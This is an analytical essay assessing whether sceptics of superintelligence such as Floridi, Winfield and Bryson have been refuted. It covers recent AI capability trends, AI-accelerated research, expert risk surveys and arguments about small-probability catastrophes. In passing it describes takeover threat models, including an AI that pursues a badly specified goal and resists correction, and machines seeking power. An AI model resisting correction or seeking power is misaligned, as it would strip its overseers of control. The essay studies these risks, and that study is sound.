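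The judges in the 2025 experiment could usually see through the tricks that Floridi thought every program still relied on. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, fooled them only 23% of the time. Floridi could still blame the judges for the result. He had complained that Loebner interrogators wasted their turns on questions such as "do you like ice cream?", and in the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them.

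These results don't show that GPT-4.5 understands anything. GPT-4o, which is far more capable than ELIZA at almost any task, scored slightly lower than ELIZA, at 21%. In the 2023 study, judges relied mostly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. The test seems to measure how well a machine can pass for a person, which is a narrower skill than intelligence. Floridi's driving-test comparison therefore still holds, and he can accept the result without granting that machines think. But he can no longer use the earlier failures as evidence that AI was getting no closer, because by the measure he chose, it then got closer.

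Ordinary chatbots now also routinely work out what "it" refers to in sentences like Floridi's "The car could not fit in the parking space because it was too small." This is hard for a program because grammar alone doesn't settle the answer. If the last word were "big", "it" would be the car instead of the space, so a listener has to know something about cars and spaces. The 2015 Loebner entrant could not work this out and changed the subject. Today's chatbots may use statistics rather than picture a car, but Floridi had offered the sentence as a sign that there had been no progress.

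### The vacuum cleaner and the credit card

The Roomba, Floridi's example, still does not make bookings. But in December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects.

His sentence remains true, since a Dot is not a vacuum cleaner and shops for its user, not "for itself". But his underlying point, that a machine only gets better at its own job, is true of a vacuum cleaner and not of language models, which companies trained to continue text and then adapted to write programs, operate websites and spend money. Shopping agents do fit his idea of enveloping, because online shops had already reduced buying to forms and buttons. They are evidence against his picture of machines that each do one thing,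 but are mostly consistent with his explanation of why machines succeed.

### What Moore's law left out

Floridi argued that the trend behind the forecasts was running out. In 2016 he noted that Gordon Moore himself had admitted there was a physical limit to how many transistors would fit on a circuit, and in 2022 he wrote that the law no longer held without significant innovations. He was right that transistors can't shrink for ever. The mistake was to treat this as a limit on AI, when the computation that goes usefully into a system depends on three things multiplied together:

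useful computation = money spent × computation per unit of money × efficiency of the algorithms

Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. At its full pace of one doubling every two years, that number would have grown 32-fold in ten years. A company can get the same increase in total by buying 32 times as many chips, provided that it can run them in parallel. This works well for neural networks, because training them consists largely of multiplications that many processors can carry out at once. AI companies bought vast numbers of chips and linked them together. Floridi had expected the industry to need some other technical solution, and mentioned quantum computing, but using more ordinary chips turned out to be enough.

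The third term grew as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers that he had expected to keep working and that so far have:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text;
- reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and gets a reward for success;
- extra computation at the time of answering, so that it can work through a problem at length;
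- software that lets it use tools and act in many steps.

Cheaper transistors help with all four, but none of them depends on transistors continuing to shrink on Moore's schedule.

Floridi's best objection was that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. By that reasoning, he should have seen that the end of Moore's law doesn't show where machine abilities will stop.

### Proofs

The most striking evidence against Floridi's 2022 claim that machines are "no cleverer than a toaster" comes from mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes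 equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in late October, and he warned that validation could take several years. By late October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

These results can't have come from looking up the answers, because nobody had them. They also weaken Bishop's argument from insight, which relied on Penrose's claim that mathematicians do something no computer does. If mathematicians do have a special faculty, machines evidently didn't need it to solve problems that had defeated those mathematicians. Floridi's view fits the results more easily, since he always said that machines would succeed at some tasks beyond human abilities and that this would require no understanding. Todd describes AI in mathematics as arguably already capable of "beyond-human-level problem solving", which is compatible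 with Floridi's view.

### Longer tasks

A theorem is one kind of achievement, and a dangerous machine would need many kinds. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure of progress that requires no opinion about what intelligence is. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each. An agent usually does worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline, which one can write as

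p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b is the steepness of the decline. The agent's time horizon is h, because the chance is one half when t equals h. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

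In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model, meaning the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take people, was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law.

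Floridi would ask where the curve flattens. METR has looked for a flattening and reports no evidence of one so far, but it doesn't claim there is no ceiling. As with the turkeys, early data can't show where the ceiling is.

The exact number of hours is less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

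Test tasks also differ greatly from ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. His comparison most weakens predictions of imminent superintelligence that extrapolate from METR's measurements.

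AI models remain particularly weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar pattern: a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where machines can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best. A fourth measure did not accelerate in the same way, though Epoch had too little earlier data on it to be confident.

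Floridi anticipated this pattern when he predicted that machines would do best at activities that people can make like chess. Proof and programming largely fit that description, while designing a useful experiment does not. But he underestimated how much intellectual work could be made like chess.

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

Bostrom's equation for an intelligence explosion made growth depend on effort divided by difficulty, and Wilks called it decorative because nobody had measured the quantities. METR has now measured something close to their ratio at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing staff surveys and data on the company's released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

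METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

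This is the first serious evidence for the mechanism that Good described in 1965, but it has weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

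AI progress has also roughly doubled in speed without yet becoming an explosion. In Bostrom's terms, effort divided by difficulty has doubled, but progress will keep accelerating only if effort keeps growing faster than difficulty. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this condition into three links: better models have to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research, and more research has to produce better models. He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. The second could still fail, because researchers need chips to run experiments and may have to wait for them however many AI assistants they have. The speed-up so far refutes the view that a shortage of chips would prevent any gain from extra labour, but not the view that the shortage will matter later. Davidson concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable"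 and that the question "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

Others think superintelligence is closer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

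Floridi used his turkeys to ridicule naive extrapolation, and a single doubling is little evidence to extrapolate from. But the turkeys are no longer a good reason to ignore the idea of an intelligence explosion, because the feedback it would require now appears to exist in a weak form.

### The other side's record

Forecasters have long predicted too early that a machine would pass the Turing test. Turing's date passed without a convincing winner, and so did 2018, the year by which Schmidt believed a machine would pass, according to Floridi in the Financial Times. The words Floridi quoted in 2022 are more cautious, since Schmidt had said that "many people in AI" thought it was close. Those people were about seven years too early, a large error for a five-year forecast, though a machine did eventually pass. Schmidt later made a better forecast. Todd names him as one of the few who foresaw,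 in July 2025, how fast AI would advance in mathematics, a forecast that the American AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Kurzweil's predicted dates have not yet arrived. Floridi joked that Kurzweil had picked 2029 because it came after his eightieth birthday, but the date is near enough for most readers to check. *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) disputes Altman's remark that we are already in the singularity. The remark is wrong because people can still direct AI systems, switch them off, and do much of the research that improves them.

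Over the past two years, forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

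Todd is not neutral, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he counts his own wrong forecasts, and most of the outcomes are public. His review is weaker as evidence about AI's effects on the world. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large impact on employment or economic output by now.

The boldest forecasts have not always underestimated progress, either. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast already looked much too conservative. She had predicted that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR's November figure of 27 hours was well inside that range, although the harder tasks make the comparison rough.

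### What has not happened

As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, and no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Bostrom or the 2023 statement on extinction described. The best systems surpass people at a growing number of tasks, but they do not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low.

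Floridi's central forecast has therefore held for more than ten years, but this is only weak evidence for it. Suppose that in 2015 one person was certain superintelligence would never come, and another gave it a 10% chance of arriving by now. The first gave a 100% probability to its absence today and the second gave 90%, so its absence favours the first by only ten to nine. Floridi said "never", and the people he was arguing with mostly expected superintelligence to take decades, so most of the period each forecast covers is still ahead. The reasons he gave for "never" can be checked sooner, and those about performance have held up badly.

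## Does a small chance of catastrophe deserve attention?

Someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely still has to decide whether a very unlikely catastrophe is worth preparing for. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, but they ignore dangers they consider too improbable. Alan Winfield and Luciano Floridi both argued that superintelligence is too unlikely to be worth preparing for.

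### Faster-than-light travel

Winfield's first article on the subject in 2014 was about likelihood. Ray Kurzweil had told the Observer that robots would outsmart people by 2029, and Winfield replied that March in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), on the robotics site Robohub. He argued that human intelligence is of several kinds, including emotional and social, that it depends on having a body, and that it takes years of upbringing to develop. In his view, computing power alone would no more produce it than a heap of marble would produce a cathedral. He thought engineers would need new theories, and was confident they would not succeed within 15 years. Language models have since learned to handle a wide range of problems without a body or a new theory of intelligence, though 2029 has yet to arrive. Winfield's forecast also covered only 15 years, so it gives little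 reason to rule out robots smarter than humans in later decades.

In August 2014, Winfield told Guardian readers in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* that the "doomsayers" who expected ever cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity were simply wrong. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, an extract that Robohub posted that September, makes a different argument. Winfield asks the reader to suppose that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century, and then imagines describing the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. In this scenario, the reader forgets about climate change and wants to stop all research on faster-than-light travel. Winfield called this "the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis" and thought that people who worried about the singularity were committing it.

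The name Winfield uses comes from the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is himself one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis*, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no clues. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. Singling Snodgrass out without evidence is already an injustice to him, even though the detective hasn't accused him of anything.

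Yudkowsky imagines a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and supposes that each piece of evidence halves the number of boxes it could be in. It takes about 27 pieces to cut the billion to ten, and only four more to give better than even odds of picking the right box. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to shortlist a possibility, which is why he thinks "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence".

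Winfield was right that a vivid scenario can frighten people without becoming any more probable, and the literature on superintelligence is full of vivid scenarios. But the fallacy is raising a possibility without evidence, so the charge holds only if there was none. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, and nobody has ever seen an example of it. Human brains, however, prove that matter can produce human-level intelligence, and there was no comparable evidence against Snodgrass. Whether engineers can match that intelligence, and whether the result would be dangerous, is open to argument.

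Winfield's own list of proper worries also weakens his case. It included bioterrorism as well as climate change, though no terrorist has ever caused a global catastrophe with a pathogen. The case for worrying about bioterrorism is that pathogens exist, techniques for altering them are improving, and the result could be terrible. One can make the same kind of argument about AI.

### Teapots and vampires

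Floridi's version of the argument uses Bertrand Russell's teapot analogy. Russell remarked in 1952 that nobody could disprove the existence of a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars if it was too small for any telescope to detect. That would be no reason to believe in it. In his 2022 article, Floridi called the singularity "a case of teapotism" because he thought it had nothing in its favour except logical possibility.

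He had also heard people at specialist conferences say that it was better to be safe than sorry. He replied that, by that logic, everyone should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire.

Floridi and Winfield are right that bare possibility is no reason to act. A superintelligence could conceivably destroy humanity or save it from an asteroid, so if conceivability were enough, it would be a reason both to stop building one and to hurry up. Some of Floridi's opponents did argue badly on this point. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), a furious reply to his Financial Times article, defended the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as a matter of "unknown unknowns" and pointed out that something can still happen even if it hasn't happened yet, which could be said of any imagined danger.

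The two analogies differ, however, because Russell's teapot concerns only what to believe. The teapot threatens nobody, so nobody has to decide what to do about it. The stake is closer to the real problem, because carrying one takes little effort and would save the life of anyone who did meet a vampire. People don't carry one because they have no evidence that vampires exist. If several respected biologists announced that their laboratories were trying to breed vampires and were getting closer every year, carrying a stake would seem more reasonable.

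Floridi accepted that an unlikely disaster can deserve preparation, but he disputed whether there was any evidence for the singularity. He contrasted it with an earthquake in Japan, which people there sensibly prepare for without knowing when it will come. He said he would reconsider if someone pointed to anything in present or foreseeable computer science that made superintelligence "even remotely plausible".

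### "Big bang, low bar"

Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk, thought critics were using the wrong standard of evidence. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. The title is meant as a slogan for a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

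Hospitals and courts already work this way, as he shows with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both, how much evidence people demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

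Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed with them at first but gave way when NASA objected, with one NASA manager asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

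NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers were close and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

For AI, Price wanted a much stricter standard than the shuttle's and suggested commercial aviation. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and offered this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction multiplied by eight billion:

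| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Serious accidents per commercial flight | 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management's aim for the shuttle | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100 | NASA engineers' estimate for the shuttle | 80 million |

An expected death is an average over possible outcomes. In reality, either nobody would die or everybody would.

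The comparison with aviation is loose, because there are millions of flights but humanity can go extinct only once. Price also doesn't say whether his limit applies to each new AI system, each year or the technology as a whole. The limit is also very strict. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to about 800 expected deaths. More people than that die on the world's roads every day, so by this measure the risk would deserve rather less effort than road safety. At 1 in 100, the expected toll is comparable to that of the Second World War. These figures are more useful for deciding how much attention to give the risk than for deciding whether to give it any.

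They also don't show what to do. The value of a precaution depends on how far it lowers the risk:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × 8 billion

The number of lives a research programme would save depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. A cut from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, its size is a reason to look for a way, but not to adopt any particular measure. Price's rule therefore supports research into the danger much more directly than it supports, for example, a ban, which would have drawbacks of its own. The British government took a similar position in a written answer of December 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). It said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and it gave its AI Security Institute the job of building an evidence base.

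### How sure does a sceptic have to be?

Price argues that people like Floridi bear a heavier burden of proof than those who take the risk seriously, because wrongly ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly studying an imaginary one. Price asks whether the dismissive experts have realistically estimated the chance that they are mistaken.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Floridi's argument against superintelligence is sound, and that if it is sound the risk is zero. Suppose also that if it is unsound, the risk of extinction is only 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

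0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times Price's limit. Few philosophical arguments deserve 99% confidence, and several of Floridi's reasons concerning what machines can do have already fared badly.

A sceptic might instead point out that the case for concern has five steps and fails if any one of them does. But someone who gives each step a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, still arrives at 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10 million. Reaching the limit would require a chance of about 1 in 25 at each step. A person can hold that view, but finding the conclusion implausible is far from enough to justify it.

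### Pascal's mugging

The NASA manager's sarcasm about April hinted at a serious objection. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the possible loss is big enough, it seems nobody could ever launch anything.

The problem is known as Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, asked how a rational mind could avoid "being dominated by tiny probabilities of vast utilities", and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short comic dialogue. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet anyway. He says he has magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and will repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word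 at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Because the mugger chooses the size of the reward, he can promise enough to outweigh whatever probability Pascal names. Pascal should have kept to the defence he gave earlier in the conversation, when the mugger raised his offer to 20,000 livres and Pascal replied that so large a repayment was much less likely.

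Extinction differs from the mugger's offer because nobody can inflate the number of people alive to win the argument. That protection disappears if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Future generations could include trillions of people or more, so even a one in a quadrillion chance of saving them starts to seem well worth the effort. Price's reasoning is safest when it counts only people alive now, and it holds without counting anyone else.

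Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. His main reply is that the objection doesn't apply here, since the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Yudkowsky had made the general point in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), where he complained that people who hear of a huge payoff wrongly assume that its probability must be minute. But Price's evidence for his reply is thin. He cites a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a central concern, so a skeptic could fairly ask for evidence from people less worried about AI.

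### From teapot to earthquake

People in Tokyo prepare for earthquakes because geologists know what causes them, they have struck repeatedly in the past, and experts expect more. Superintelligence has no such record, so the case for preparing for it has to rest on an explanation of how it could cause a catastrophe, on where the technology is heading, and on expert opinion.

Some European academics objected that warnings of extinction did not explain how AI could cause it. After the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in 2023, Nello Cristianini wrote in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* (2023) that he was willing to work on reducing any such risk, but that the signatories should say how it could come about. Another comment, collected by the Science Media Centre (a British press office for science), noted that the US Senate had twice asked Sam Altman of OpenAI for his worst case,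 and that he had replied only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

That was a fair complaint about a statement of 22 words. Longer works do describe a mechanism, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal and resists correction, but only in general terms. General terms can be enough, since anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. But that prediction draws on thousands of earlier games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The mechanism has more support than Russell's teapot, though much less than an established theory such as plate tectonics.

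The trend is easier to establish, because AI agents now complete tasks that take people many hours and have begun to speed up AI research. However, this trend in capability does not directly measure how often capable machines act against people.

### What the experts estimate

Floridi distrusted expert predictions. He recalled that Bill Gates had promised in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, and that Hawking had declared philosophy dead in 2011. Such blunders are a good reason not to treat any forecast as precise, but they don't justify replacing an expert's 5% with zero, because an unreliable expert's estimate may be too low as well as too high.

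Expert warnings are also some evidence of danger. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on Snodgrass objected that someone who hears "don't touch the stove when it's red" is right to take that possibility more seriously than countless others, because the person giving the warning probably knows something. How strong that evidence is depends on who gives the warning and what they were asked.

A short version of the survey by Müller and Bostrom came out in 2014, the year of Winfield's articles. Its respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines, and even the most-cited researchers among them did not consider the risk of catastrophe negligible. The survey had weaknesses, but it was already enough to distinguish the hypothesis from an arbitrary one.

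In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 AI researchers. They asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

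The 5% figure can't be converted into 400 million expected deaths, because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who expected people to live on comfortably under the control of machines could have given a high answer. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make researchers good at forecasting its effects on the world, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

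The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Researchers put an adapted version of the same question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The event was about AI and extinction, so the audience was presumably more worried than most people. The researchers also listed the changed wording and the progress of AI since 2023 among the likely reasons for the gap.

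Individual estimates, which are judgments rather than measurements, vary even more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Other experts say it is practically zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes much of the spread to different definitions of doom and assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

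But Price's argument doesn't depend on a measurement. If the researchers' median overstated the risk of extinction a thousandfold, the true figure would be 1 in 20,000. That is still 500 times his limit, and it would mean 400,000 expected deaths. To dismiss superintelligence as too improbable to deserve attention, a critic would have to show that the researchers' answers contain almost no information.

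### Winfield and the autopilot

Winfield's university, UWE Bristol, interviewed him after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's public warning in 2023. In the interview, *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he said he was still not worried about AI systems becoming more intelligent than humans, because they had no understanding of what they produced. But he was very worried about faked text, audio and video. He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and he called on the developers of AI systems to "prove to the world that the technology is safe and in good hands".

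He had been asking for that kind of proof for years. In October 2017 he told the House of Lords committee on AI that AIs are engineered systems like washing machines (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2017). He wanted systems whose failure could cause serious harm to meet the same standards of provable safety as aircraft autopilots. He opposed using deep learning in such systems unless people could find out why it made its decisions, and he agreed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already failed that test.

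Price also took his standard from aviation, and the two men are closer than their views on superintelligence suggest. Before an autopilot can be certified, its manufacturer has to show that it almost certainly won't crash, even if there is no evidence that it probably will. Dismissing a crash as science fiction would not meet that requirement.

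## Does the fear mistake tools for people?

Joanna Bryson shared Winfield's view of AI systems as engineered products, and she used it to explain the fear of an AI takeover. In her account, people who expect AI to take over have mistaken a tool for a person. When they see a machine use language or win at chess, they assume it must also want what people want, including power.

*Just Another Artifact* (1998), by Bryson and Philip Kime, begins with a workshop at Tufts University, near Boston, in March 1995. The participants, who included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. The paper was a response to that kind of talk. Bryson and Kime reworked it in 2011 as *Just an Artifact*.

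### Servants with owners

Bryson and Kime argue that people define themselves by comparison with other animals, the creatures most like them. People have therefore come to treat whatever separates them from animals, especially language, mathematics and reason, as the essence of being human. As a result, a machine that shows any of these abilities looks like a fellow person.

Some people respond to robots with sympathy. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) recalls working in the mid-1990s on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical.

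Others respond with fear. Human beings are intelligent and, as Bryson and Kime put it, "infamously desire power", so these people expect the two to go together. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, contained no representation of power or of human society, except perhaps in the values it gave to the pieces. A human player may enjoy dominating an opponent, but the program didn't need any such feeling to play. Humans happened to evolve cleverness, ambition and love together, but a machine built to be clever won't necessarily have the other two.

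The title of the 2010 chapter has caused much offence. Bryson explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and that the word applies only because robots are not people. People design, build, own and run robots, and set their goals either directly or by choosing how they will learn, so people are responsible for what robots do. She saw no more reason to expect moral agency from a gun that aims itself than from a dishwasher. The principles of robotics that she helped to draft the same year made human responsibility a rule, and the same concern led European experts to oppose legal personhood for robots in a 2018 letter.

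She worried about what happens when people forget this. Her example was an unstaffed railway station. The ticket machines work well and may offer more languages than a rural clerk could, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise and find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages, but it has also limited its responsibility to what the machines can handle.

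Bryson argued that a robot that takes all its goals from its owner can be thought of as an extension of the owner's mind. Applying this idea to AI as a whole, Bryson (2015) told Observer readers that AI "just makes us smarter" and that it is "wrong to think of it as alien". Humanity keeps creating dangers as it gets smarter, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, and she saw the question as whether people could keep regulating themselves, AI included. She thought they were doing pretty well so far, though nobody could guarantee that they would make no mistakes.

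Bryson extended this argument in a 2018 statement to British parliamentarians about AI and future generations. She defined intelligence as turning perception into action, and thought humans dominate the planet because they share the results of their thinking efficiently. She called language "the first AI" and writing one of the best examples of a sudden jump to superintelligence. On this account, superintelligence consists of people with tools and arrived thousands of years ago.

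She also argued that no machine could be all-knowing, because computation takes time, energy and space, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 100 possible actions at each step, there are 100² = 10,000 two-step plans to compare, and 100¹⁰, or 100 billion billion, ten-step plans. This rules out a machine that considers everything. But people have taken over most of the planet under the same limit, and a dangerous machine would only have to search better than they do.

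### Stories and false alarms

In *AI Ethics* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh looked for the fear's cultural roots, connecting it with religious ideas of apocalypse and older stories about creations that escape their makers, such as the golem of Jewish legend and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Such stories present humans and machines as competitors. He wanted readers to consider other ways of picturing the relationship, including non-Western ones.

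*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research on why people see minds where there may be none. In a classic experiment, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One theory is that this habit evolved because mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator wastes only a little energy.

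Price's rule for AI relies on the same asymmetry, so the theory supports both sides. It gives a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that a machine is plotting something, but a creature that reacts to every possible threat will sometimes be right. Whether the fear is justified in this case depends on how AI systems work, and neither Frankenstein nor the triangles can settle that.

### Power without ambition

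Bryson argues that machines have no desires of their own and so will not seek power. She also argues that the danger lies in the people who build and use them, as Floridi did when he blamed "humanity at large". A person could accept either of Bryson's claims without the other.

Nick Bostrom was due to speak after Bryson at the 2018 event, and when she posted her statement online, she added the replies she would have liked to make. She credited the most important one to the American computer scientist Ed Felten: "we aren't going to build apes." She wrote that nobody would collect every human ability in one system and then give it an ape's motivations. Companies have since gone a long way towards collecting those abilities in general-purpose language models, though they have not set out to add an ape's motivations.

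Bostrom's argument does not assume that machines will have human ambitions. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake, even one as strange as counting grains of sand. So he agrees with Bryson that intelligence does not bring human ambition with it, but he would add that expecting a very clever machine to be wise and gentle is anthropomorphism too.

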